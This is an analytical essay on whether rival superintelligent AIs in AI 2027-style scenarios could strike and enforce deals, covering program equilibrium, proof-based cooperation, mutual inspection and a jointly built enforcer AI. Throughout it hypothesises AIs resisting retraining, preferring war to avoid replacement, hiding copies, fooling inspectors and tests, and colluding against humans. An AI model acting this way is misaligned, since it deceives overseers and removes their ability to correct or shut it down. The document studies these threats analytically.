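Powell mentions a similar problem in politics, where one Congress can't bind the next. An AI company has more control than voters do, because it can retrain, replace or shut down an AI that signed a deal. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 in October, and DeepCent freezes its own copies soon after. China's leaders don't know about the deal, so they might replace Deep-2 simply because a better model is available. The new AI would have no reason to honor the deal unless Deep-2 had secretly built one into it. It's also unclear whether the new AI would inherit Deep-2's claim to half of space.

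The AIs differ in how well they can promise their future conduct. Agent-4 resists retraining and tries to give its successors its own goals, so a rival can at least expect those successors to want what Agent-4 wants. Elara-3 lets its developers correct it, which is much safer for people, but means that whether its promises are kept depends on whoever controls it later. Even if Elara-3 is honest about its intentions, it can't guarantee what its successor will do.

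An AI that expects to be replaced may even prefer war. Powell shows how this could happen when rival factions compete for power within a state. Suppose an AI directs strategy for its side. It would control 90% of its side's resources if it stayed in charge and 10% if it were replaced. In peace, it has a 30% chance of staying in charge, so it can expect 34% of whatever its side gets. If its side wins a war, that chance rises to 80%, and it can expect 74%. With a 60% chance of winning and 80% of the resources surviving, war gives it 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.74, or about 36% of the total. No deal can match that, because the AI would expect only 34% even if its side got everything peacefully.

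Some copies or variants of an AI may also break a deal that the others keep. In Mohseni's model, variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that withholds the share it owes therefore outgrows one that hands it over, unless it loses at least that much in penalties. Suppose the deal requires each variant to give up 25% of its resources, and monitors take half of a cheat's resources if they catch it. If they catch 40% of cheats, cheats lose 20% on average and outgrow the honest variants, but if they catch 60%, cheats lose 30% and die out.

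If the monitors come from the same population as the variants they check, cheating can become self-sustaining. With the 60% detection rate, honest variants outcompete cheats as long as cheats make up less than a sixth of the population. Above that share, too few honest monitors remain, and the cheats take over. Agent-4 has put its weights online for anyone to run, so it may be unable to commit all its copies to the deal, even if most of them intend to keep it.

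The parties can make a deal more durable by writing it to cover successors as well as the AIs that sign it. They could agree not to deploy a new AI until the others have checked that it will honor the terms. They should also make sure the successor benefits from keeping the deal, since it may not care about its predecessor's promises.

### Remedies

The table shows several remedies applied to the earlier example, in which war destroys 20% of the yield and fighting now is worth 6.40 units to the declining side.

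| Arrangement | Most that waiting can be worth | Does the declining side fight? |
|---|---|---|
| The rising side can renegotiate after a year | 2.52 | Yes |
| Shares follow power, at 40% this year and 10% afterward | 2.30 | Yes |
| The fall to 10% takes seven equal yearly steps | 6.43 | No |
| A limit on growth keeps its chance of winning at 36% or more | 6.47 | No |
| It receives assets yielding 0.3 a year that nobody can seize | 6.70 | No |

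Adjusting shares to match each side's power is least useful against a large, sudden shift. It removes the rising side's reason to break the deal by giving it in advance what it would have demanded later, which is the outcome the declining side fights to avoid. Such adjustments make more sense when power changes slowly or when neither side knows which will become stronger.

Transfers in stages work better if the declining side gets most of its payment early. Powell notes that loans, foreign aid, and anything else that increases what the rising side can commit to paying will help. Elara-3 could not borrow galaxies to pay with, so it would have to use resources available now, such as chips and energy. Stages can also help with disarmament, because neither side has to become defenseless all at once. But they help little with engineered viruses, because Agent-4 could regrow its whole stockpile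 from one hidden sample.

Limits on growth address the cause directly. The rising side may want them too because, as Fearon points out, a state can avoid a preventive attack by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it. Under the old European practice of compensation, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some as well. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* likewise recommends a cap on AI capabilities. In the 50/25/25 scenario, a treaty shuts down most AI chips and later sets a speed limit on AI development. The deal probably needs this remedy most, because Elara-3 could otherwise become superintelligent long before anyone receives territory in space. But limits also increase the advantage a side can gain by secretly continuing to grow, since the others have stopped.

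Assets that are hard to seize protect the weaker side after the limits end. In the example, the rising side would agree to provide them, because it would keep at least 13.3 units instead of the 9.6 it could expect from war. For AIs, these assets might be distant settlements in space or a part of the supply chain only the weaker side controls. Mohseni shows that a group that controls a supply has leverage only if the AI can't get the same thing elsewhere. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A chip factory would therefore protect Agent-4 only until Elara-3 could build its own.

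The safest assets would be valuable to their owner but useless for attack, and these are hard to find. A settlement in space is difficult to capture, but an AI could also use it to build weapons and more copies of itself. A superintelligence might also find a way to seize assets that looked safe when the parties signed the deal. Hard-to-seize assets would therefore work best alongside a limit on growth that keeps either side from getting far enough ahead to seize them.

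## Can the AIs check each other's commitments?

An AI, unlike a government, can give its rival the complete instructions that determine its decisions. If both sides do this and each understands the other's instructions, neither has to rely on the other's word.

Game theorists study this with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other before it chooses. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a player who defects alone, which leaves the other with 0. The usual argument for defecting in a single round depends on the other player's action staying the same. Here, a player who switches to a defecting program may also change what the other program does, and end up with 1 point instead of 5.

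*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds, each with $10,000 and an AI manager. Both funds value climate donations at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000, but either could get 50,000 by cleaning its streets while the other gives to the climate. If the managers' code is public, each can donate to the climate on condition that the other's code does the same.

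### Cooperating with an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that a very simple program is enough to sustain cooperation. The program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This is a *program equilibrium*, a stable outcome of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Cooperation holds even if the players meet only once and have no reputation to lose.

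The same method works for any number of players and many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that programs can stabilize any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to minimize its score. Some of these outcomes are quite unequal. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives them averages of 1.8 and 3.8 points respectively. The first player accepts this because any other program would get it only 1 point. Reading code can make a split stable, but the sides still have to choose the split and avoid committing to incompatible demands.

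This program's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two versions would defect against each other if one contained an extra comment, or if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. The charitable funds' managers would probably fail the test too, because each needs code for its own causes. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but AIs with different goals can't be completely identical.

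Looser comparisons of the text are easy to fool. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Proving that the other side will cooperate

A better program would check what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot will never cooperate with a program that defects against it.

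Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this result is less obvious. Each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It applies to any statement P for which a proof system can show that if P is provable, then P is true. In that case, the theorem says, the system can prove P itself. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate":

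1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. It shows that the second FairBot cooperates, so the first FairBot finds it and cooperates. The second does the same.
2. So if P is provable, P is true. The proof system can work this out from the two programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P is true". If L were provable, the system could prove both L and that L is provable, and from these it could prove P. So if L is provable, then P is provable and, by assumption, true. This conditional is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L, and P follows.

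FairBots cooperate when they find a proof that they will cooperate, so the outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. Two programs that each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect end up defecting, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, because the same theorem gives each a proof that the other will defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could defect and get 5 points. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which defects against such programs but cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Before it cooperates, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. If Elara-3 let Agent-4 see that it would keep the 50/25/25 deal whatever the others did, Agent-4 could break the deal for the same reason. An AI that shows its decision-making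 to a rival therefore has to show both that it would cooperate and that it would retaliate.

The original FairBot can search forever, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length. Two FairBots with such limits cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ and the programs are written in different languages. If either limit is too low to find the proof, both defect.

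Proofs about other programs' searches can be very hard to find. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used computer-checked proofs to work out how a collection of such programs would play each other. Even in their main set of eight short programs, the outcomes of two match-ups depend on an unsolved problem about how long it takes to prove that another program's search will fail.

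### Running the other program

Another approach is to simulate the opponent and copy what it does. If both programs do this, they never finish, because each simulation starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a random stopping rule. With a small probability, say 1%, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that.

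When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 99 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it simulated, so both players cooperate. Against this program, an opponent that always defects gets 1.04 points on average, one that cooperates half the time gets about 2.27, and one that always cooperates gets 3. The program works much like Tit for Tat, except that the earlier rounds take place in simulation.

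Simulating the other program is far simpler than searching for proofs about it. Oesterheld told Filan that a program that simulates and one that searches for proofs will cooperate with each other. The proof-searcher can easily prove that the simulator will cooperate if it does, because the simulator either cooperates at random or copies the proof-searcher's choice.

The original program doesn't generally work with three or more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends it and shows that simulating programs can stabilize every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can, if all the players see the same random numbers. Without shared random numbers, they can't stabilize some of those outcomes. Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 would therefore want a shared source of random numbers that none of them could rig.

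Simulation also requires a working copy of the opponent, and sharing one could reveal the opponent's secrets, as any inspection might. The test is useful only if the simulated AI can't tell it is in a simulation, since otherwise it could cooperate there and defect in the real deal.

### From short programs to neural networks

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long and designed to be easy to reason about. Agent-4 is a neural network whose behavior depends on an enormous number of weights that nobody chose individually. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld asked which real programs anyone could prove things about. He and Filan both regard the proof-based results as partly a metaphor for agents that have good reasons to trust each other.

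Interpretability research tries to use a network's weights and internal activity to work out what it is computing. Duclaux and colleagues expect it to help AIs identify the parts of each other's reasoning that matter for cooperation, but they say their theory needs much more work before it applies to large language models. A deal also requires a guarantee about everything the other AI might do, and finding a mechanism that favors keeping the deal doesn't rule out another that takes over once the AI is strong enough to win. The AIs in the scenario would be much better at this research than people are now, but they would also be inspecting more complicated minds, which might have arranged their own thoughts to mislead an inspector.

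Tests of behavior have a similar gap. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an AI can pass every test and behave differently elsewhere if it can tell a test from a real situation.

Instead of reading each other's minds, the AIs could each write a short program that controls only the decision covered by the deal. Such a program would be much easier to check, but it has to keep controlling that decision. In Tennenholtz's model, players submit their programs to a shared computer, which runs exactly what they submitted. Without such a computer, Elara-3 could send Agent-4 a program that honors the deal and then run a different one in its own datacenters, or replace the program a year later.

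Hidden copies are even harder to deal with. Agent-4 could open a thousand copies to inspection while a hidden copy that had agreed to nothing prepared an attack. A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues applies here. If each side can always change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, and the players don't choose programs at random, then the only stable outcomes are those of the game without code-reading. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both sides defect.

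The theorem is about perfect concealment. A hidden copy probably couldn't seize a galaxy with only a few stolen chips. It would need factories and rockets, which are hard to hide. The AIs may therefore be able to enforce the division of space by watching physical equipment, even if they can't find every copy. Such monitoring would be much less effective against engineered viruses, which a small hidden operation could release.

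### How much each side has to see

Partial knowledge of an opponent can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues tested this in computer simulations with eight simple programs, which were not language models. Each program received a probability for each of the eight opponents it might be facing. The researchers varied transparency from 0, where these probabilities gave no information about the opponent, to 1, where they identified it exactly. They also varied caution, which is how sure a program has to be that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

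When the blurring mixed up programs that behaved alike, full cooperation became stable once transparency reached 0.14 at a caution level of 50%, or 0.48 at 80%. When it mixed up programs with similar code, a transparency of 0.07 was enough at 50% caution. At 100% caution, full cooperation needed complete transparency in both cases.

The change at each threshold was abrupt. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, no population reached full cooperation below the threshold, and every population did at or above it. These results assume one answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the other answer, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

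The demanding end of this range seems more relevant to the 50/25/25 deal, because an AI that could lose everything to one deception has good reason to be cautious. Modest transparency may be enough for small, reversible exchanges, such as sharing computing power for a week. The AIs could start with those, though a clean record on small exchanges is weak evidence of what a rival will do when it can take everything.

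### Language models that read each other's code

Language models can read code, so researchers can now study these games with real AIs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understood 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by asking them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without the programs' descriptive names and comments, and 84% of the time when every name was a meaningless string.

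This is good evidence that the models followed the programs' logic instead of recognizing familiar names. Newer models would probably do better. But at 84% accuracy, the model still misjudged about 38 of the 239 programs, none of which had been designed to fool it. A rival preparing to cheat could test versions of its program on its own copy of the inspector until one passed.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents, all running on the model Kimi K2, write programs to play on their behalf. The programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. When one player takes a coin of the other's color, the other loses 2 points. In each of 10 runs, the agents wrote new programs 10 times. Before writing each one, they could see the opponent's previous program and results, and each new program could read its current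 opponent's code during play.

The researchers told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that often used feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead. Surprisingly, they did not substantially outscore their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately.

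The researchers used these scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established. In the Coin Game, plain score-maximizers replaced both.

The experiment doesn't show that reading code caused the cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterward, as the agents learned from earlier results instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies similar to Tit for Tat, which work without any access to code. Because both sides ran on the same model, the results are also weak evidence about how AIs from rival companies would behave. The rules also guaranteed that the program each agent submitted was the one that played, which is the hardest thing to guarantee in a real deal.

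### When one side can't understand the other

Inspection helps both sides only if both can do it well. Gatlen Culp asks how DeepCent's AI could tell whether the much more capable Agent-5 was deceiving it while they built their joint successor. Culp thinks that a lead of even a few months could create a huge gap in ability. Agent-5 might then understand DeepCent's AI very well, while DeepCent's AI would understand little about Agent-5.

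Culp compares this to economists' "lemon problem", named after the slang for a bad used car. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good ones worth $10,000 to a buyer, and the rest are lemons worth $2,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $6,000, the average value. If the owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, they leave the market, and only lemons remain.

The same thing could happen with offers from a stronger AI. In Culp's earlier example, DeepCent's AI would accept any share above 10% if it were sure that Agent-5 was honest. If it thought there was only a 50% chance of that, and expected to get nothing from a dishonest Agent-5, it would need more than 20%. At a 25% chance it would need more than 40%. Below about 17% it would need more than 60%, which an honest Agent-5 would refuse because it has a 40% chance of winning a war. A dishonest Agent-5 would agree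 to any of these demands, since it wouldn't intend to keep its promise, so higher demands drive away only honest partners.

A stronger AI that wanted to be trusted could help the weaker one check its commitments. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so Agent-5 could find the proof and hand it over. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy. The weaker AI would still have to be sure that the proof was about the system actually running and covered every way the stronger one could cheat. It could easily overlook a kind of attack it had never thought of.

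Agent-4 and Deep-2 are fairly evenly matched when they make their deal, so they can probably check each other reasonably well. Elara-3 is more of a problem because it has far more computing power behind it. If they wait until it is a superintelligence, they may no longer understand what they are inspecting.

### Cooperating without inspection

Similar AIs might not need to inspect each other. If two identical copies of a program face the same choice, they will both cooperate or both defect, so each can expect 3 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Thane Ruthenis, who doubts that humans could play superintelligences off against each other, describes how this might extend to AIs from different developers.

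One argument is that AIs will reason more alike as they improve, because there is a best action for any given situation and set of goals, and better reasoners will get closer to finding it. Each AI can then predict the others by looking at how it reasons itself. If it decides to conspire against humans and divide the gains honestly, it can expect the others to do the same, without exchanging any messages. If it plans to cheat, it should expect the others to cheat too, which leaves them all worse off.

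Ruthenis compares this to two criminals who have agreed to say they were at a café. If they know each other well enough, they will give the police matching details they never discussed. A third suspect who doesn't know them will tell a different story. Humans would be like the third suspect, because they don't reason as the AIs do and can't predict them. Ruthenis finds the argument plausible but doesn't rely on it, since AIs that can talk to each other could conspire in more ordinary ways.

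Philosophers disagree about whether similarity to another AI gives an AI reason to cooperate with it. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen, and cooperating is evidence that a similar AI will cooperate too. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects. Since one AI's choice doesn't cause the other's, this theory recommends defecting even against a copy. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the dispute goes back to 1969, and that the literature gives little guidance on how to build AIs that cooperate with their copies. Some learning methods produce agents that act more in line with causal decision theory, while others produce agents closer to the evidential theory. Better reasoning may not make these agents choose alike, since they can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do.

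Even an AI that follows the evidential theory needs a strong link between the two AIs' choices to justify cooperating. With the payoffs used here, if the other AI makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s). Cooperating is better only if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Copies of Agent-4 could easily meet that standard. But Agent-4 and Elara-3 have different goals, strengths and ways to cheat, so the same method of reasoning could lead one to keep the deal and the other to break it.

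An AI also has to know that its rival reasons the same way it does, and a rival that doesn't would gain by pretending to. Ruthenis answers that if cheating worked, every AI would discover it, so none could benefit. But this argument assumes that the AIs reason alike, which is what it needs to prove. To be confident of that, the AIs would probably have to inspect each other after all.

One reader of Ruthenis's argument objected that real AI services answer a short request and then forget it, without knowing who sent it or having spare computing power to model other AIs. Developers could make secret cooperation harder by running AIs this way, but that wouldn't stop the AIs in the 50/25/25 scenario, because they run for months and talk to each other directly.

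### Will trust be cheap for AIs?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about decision theory, argues that AIs will be able to coordinate much more easily than humans, for example by merging into a single AI that pursues a combination of their goals. If that is right, most difficulties with checking promises are temporary.

A critic replied that advanced AIs may not have explicit goals to combine. Even if an AI behaves as if it were maximizing something, that goal might be spread through its neural network in a form that is hard to extract. Coordination might then be harder for AIs than for people.

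Dai answered that the AIs would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that contain their goals, not write the goals down as formulas. If some AIs couldn't do this, others that could might be nearly as intelligent and outcompete them by cooperating more easily. Dai conceded that the AIs would probably still have to look inside each other's networks to bargain over how much weight each goal should get.

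The argument from competition is reasonable for a world with many AIs and plenty of time. It applies less to Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3, which have only months to reach an agreement and are limited to the minds that training produced. Each could try to build a more readable successor, but the others would then have to check that successor.

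## Can a jointly built AI enforce the deal?

AIs that can't fully inspect each other could instead build a new AI together and rely on it to enforce their deal. Each side would help design this *enforcer AI* and check the result before giving up any power. In the scenarios, it is called Consensus-1.

### Two designs under one name

One kind of enforcer polices a fixed split of resources by stopping each party from taking more than its share. The parties keep their own goals, and the enforcer doesn't need to restrict what Agent-4 does with a quarter of space. A court can likewise uphold a property line without restricting what either owner plants.

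The other kind is a merged successor, which replaces the parties and pursues a mix of their goals. It controls everything on both sides, so there is no border to police.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 jointly design their merged successor, Consensus-1, and its hardware. America replaces all of its Agent-5 chips under international monitoring. Afterward, no other AI is left to oppose Consensus-1.

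In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1's main task is to enforce a treaty, and this takes precedence over any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 also draft a public treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 enforces both the public treaty and the AIs' secret bargain, so a government that tested whether it enforces the public treaty would find that it does.

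In the 50/25/25 deal, Consensus-1 also enforces the terms by policing the parties. The AI Futures Project compares it to a government, which people accept because it stops their neighbors from stealing from them. The three AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it. Many world leaders trust it too, but they think the treaty is much narrower than it is.

All three versions include new hardware. In the two policing versions, this is treaty-compliant chips, which can run only AI systems that the treaty allows. The 50/25/25 scenario says they can run only Consensus-1. Without this restriction, a party that wanted to leave the deal could delete Consensus-1 from its own datacenters and reload its old AI. The chips also leave the parties with less hardware to run on. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 occupies most of the world's AI chips, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 have only the rest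 until they receive their territory.

The policing design is much safer for humans because it keeps a quarter of space for them whatever the other parties want. A merged successor gives humans only as much weight as its builders put in, and in the race ending the builders put in none.

### Why defecting gets riskier as replacement proceeds

Switching to the jointly built AI is dangerous, because a side that gives up its old systems first could be at the mercy of the other. In *AI 2027*, both sides replace their systems gradually, so a side that defects partway through has to fight part of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's.

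Suppose side A has strength 2, side B has strength 1, and Consensus-1 has taken over a fraction r of each side's systems. If A defects, it keeps the 2(1 − r) that still obeys it. It faces B's full strength of 1, plus the 2r of its own former strength that now upholds the treaty. A is therefore outmatched when

2(1 − r) < 1 + 2r,

which means when r is above 25%. For any strengths a and b, with a the larger, the threshold is (a − b)/2a. It never exceeds 50%, however strong A is.

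The table compares the defector's strength with everyone else's. In the slowdown ending, the United States has about five times as much computing power as China, so the last column is a rough guide to that case.

| Share of systems replaced | Equal sides | Defector twice as strong | Defector five times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 against 1.0 | 2.0 against 1.0 | 5.0 against 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.9 against 1.1 | 1.8 against 1.2 | 4.5 against 1.5 |
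| 25% | 0.75 against 1.25 | 1.5 against 1.5 | 3.75 against 2.25 |
| 30% | 0.7 against 1.3 | 1.4 against 1.6 | 3.5 against 2.5 |
| 40% | 0.6 against 1.4 | 1.2 against 1.8 | 3.0 against 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 against 1.5 | 1.0 against 2.0 | 2.5 against 3.5 |

The deal is weakest at the start, before the sides have replaced anything, because Consensus-1 can't yet help defend the treaty and the stronger side still has its full advantage. Something else has to hold the deal together until there are enough new chips.

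Even an outmatched side can gain by defecting if its share under the deal is small enough. Suppose Elara-3's side starts with 90% of all strength, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total. It is outmatched once r, the share of its systems that Consensus-1 controls, passes 44%. But if it cared only about space, and a war left space intact, it would gain by defecting whenever its chance of winning, 0.9(1 − r), was above the 25% that the deal gives it. Consensus-1 would have to control about 72% of the systems on Elara-3's side to remove that incentive. The slowdown ending calls for a supermajority of chips, which seems wiser than the bare majority in the 50/25/25 scenario.

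These calculations assume that both sides replace their systems at the same pace. Suppose two equal sides agree to move together, but B secretly stands still while A replaces 30%. A would then have a strength of 0.7 against 1.3 if it defected, while B would have 1 against 1. In the slowdown ending, both sides upgrade their datacenters in steps to finish at around the same time. When one side is much stronger, though, it might make sense for that side to go first. With strengths of 2 and 1, B is outmatched from the start, so the main danger is that A defects, and this danger passes once Consensus-1 controls a quarter of A's systems.

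The argument also assumes that the enforcers stay loyal to the treaty and can fight for it. But A's new chips are in A's buildings and use A's electricity. If A could cut their power, it would lose their strength but wouldn't have to fight them. With strengths of 2 and 1, A would then be outmatched only when r was above 50%, and with strengths of 5 and 1, only above 80%. To prevent this, the enforcers would need control of their own power supply and guards, which would be hard to get from a government that thinks it is signing an arms control treaty.

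Finally, strengths may not simply add up. A side could replace the systems that matter least in a war and keep the ones that fly its drones. Agent-4's engineered viruses are just as deadly whichever AI runs on the world's chips. *AI 2027* treats hidden datacenters as less of a problem, because the AIs on the new chips have a duty to find and expose them once those chips make up most of a country's infrastructure.

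The same arithmetic applies decades later in space. If strength there is proportional to territory, Agent-4 and Deep-2 together have 75 units and Elara-3's side has 25. Consensus-1 and Elara-3's side could outmatch the other two combined only if Consensus-1 ran on more than a third of the systems in Agent-4 and Deep-2's territory. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to accept its presence there permanently, and no such term appears in the scenario.

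### Merging goals

A *values handshake* is an agreement between AIs to replace themselves with one AI that pursues all their goals, weighted by each side's strength. If A would win a war 60% of the time and B would win 40% of the time, the successor maximizes

0.6 × U<sub>A</sub> + 0.4 × U<sub>B</sub>.

U<sub>A</sub> and U<sub>B</sub> measure how well an outcome serves A's and B's goals, respectively. The sides have to agree on a common scale, for example from 0 for getting nothing to 1 for getting everything. Otherwise, A could double its influence by counting in units half the size.

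A merged AI can put every resource to its best use without any trading. Suppose that half of 100 star systems suit A's projects and the other half suit B's. A system is worth 3 points to the side it suits and 1 point to the other. If the sides divide the systems 60/40 without regard to type, A gets 120 points and B gets 80. A merged AI would instead weight A's points by 0.6 and B's by 0.4. A system that suits A then counts for 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 in A's projects and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 in B's, while one that suits B counts for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 in A's projects and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in B's. The merged AI therefore uses each system for the side it suits, and both sides get 150 points.

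Weights of 60/40 don't guarantee a 60/40 split, however. If every system suited both sides equally well, and both valued systems in proportion to their number, the merged AI would use all 100 for A because A has the larger weight. B would get nothing and would have done better to fight. If each side's value rose with the square root of its share, A would get about 69% of the systems. If it rose with the logarithm, the split would be exactly 60/40.

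Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that an agent can be efficient while serving one party and ignoring the other, but the ignored party would not agree to build it. The deal must also give each party more than its fallback outcome. Critch suggests changing the parties' goals very slightly, so that returns diminish a little and the agent can aim for a particular compromise.

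### When the parties disagree about the facts

According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, an agent that efficiently serves several parties maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their goals if they agree on how likely each outcome is. Critch's main result is a proof that the weights must change over time if the parties disagree. The agent multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the agent has since observed, so influence shifts toward whoever predicted better. The agent must also use each party's own beliefs to estimate how much an action would help that party.

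In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) explain this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that arrangement.

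A robot with fixed, equal weights would never give the whole cake to one person. If the cake were red, giving it all to Alice would score 0.5 × 30 = 15, and cutting it in half would score 20. Under Critch's rule, seeing a red cake shifts the weights from 50/50 to 90/10, so giving it all to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half still scores 20. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob their 27.

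The same thing would happen in a merger between AIs. Suppose A and B start with weights of 60% and 40% and disagree about whether a new kind of spacecraft can reach other galaxies. A thinks there is an 80% chance that it can, and B thinks there is a 20% chance.

| What happens | A's weight before adjustment | B's weight before adjustment | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spacecraft works | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 86% and 14% |
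| The spacecraft fails | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 27% and 73% |

A expects an average weight of 74%, and B expects 61%. Both expect to gain, which can make a merger easier to agree on, but one of them will get less than it expected.

Over many predictions, the loser could end up with almost nothing. If ten events occurred and B had given each one half the probability that A did, B's weight would fall from 40% to less than 0.1%. This should worry any party that merges with a much better forecaster, such as a human government merging its interests with a superintelligence's. The weaker forecaster could protect itself by adopting the other side's beliefs before the merger, since the weights stay fixed when both sides hold the same beliefs. But it would have to trust the other side to report those beliefs honestly, and Critch notes that parties may have reasons to misstate both their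 beliefs and their fallback outcomes.

The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. That would be strange for two very capable AIs, since each would normally treat the other's disagreement as evidence. Critch suggests that a party with useful private information might trade it for a larger weight.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behavior in a simple environment, a far simpler case than merging two superintelligences.

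Critch and Russell also warn that the parties must stay willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets. If the spacecraft fails, A's weight drops from 60% to 27%. If A still controls most of its old systems then, it may prefer to fight. The AIs would therefore want to finish replacing themselves before any large disagreement is settled.

### Can the builders get it right?

Consensus-1 is an AI, so its builders have to give it exactly the goals they intend. This is the alignment problem, which OpenBrain failed to solve with Agent-4. *AI 2027* replies that the problem will be solved by the time it matters. A developer that can align a superintelligence to a company's written rules can also align one to a treaty. In the race ending, Agent-4 learns how its own neural network works and rewrites much of it as readable code to produce Agent-5. AIs that can do this have a reasonable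 chance of building an enforcer with the goals they intend.

Gatlen Culp gives Agent-4 a 7.4% chance of solving alignment well enough in the one month the story allows. The figure is an intuition, and it is for aligning Agent-5, which has to serve only Agent-4. A jointly built AI would have to serve more than one parent.

The builders in the 50/25/25 scenario are in a harder position. None of them is a superintelligence yet, and they deploy Consensus-1 within a few months of starting its design. The treaty makes AI training impossible during those months. The scenario describes Consensus-1 as more powerful than its builders but doesn't explain where they train it. They would presumably need an exemption for one datacenter they could all watch.

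The AI Futures Project acknowledges the risk. Once Consensus-1 is running on most chips, the three AIs are fairly but not entirely certain that they have built the deal into its goals.

How much risk of a faulty Consensus-1 each party should accept depends on how well it would do in a war. Suppose a fault would leave every party with nothing. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have a 10% chance of winning a war and get 75% of space under the deal, so they should accept Consensus-1 unless they think it is more than 87% likely to be faulty. Now suppose Elara-3's side values space at 100 and Earth at 200, and that even a victory would destroy half of Earth's value. With a 90% chance of winning, war is worth 180 to it. A working deal, which gives it Earth and 25% of space, is worth 225, so it should refuse if the chance of a fault is above 20%. Agent-4 and Deep-2 might therefore want to go ahead with a design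 that Elara-3 ought to reject.

A fault would also be very hard to fix, because Consensus-1 resists retraining. If it didn't, the strongest party could retrain it to favor that party. The builders could let it accept changes that every party approves, but a party that gained from the fault would refuse to approve the fix.

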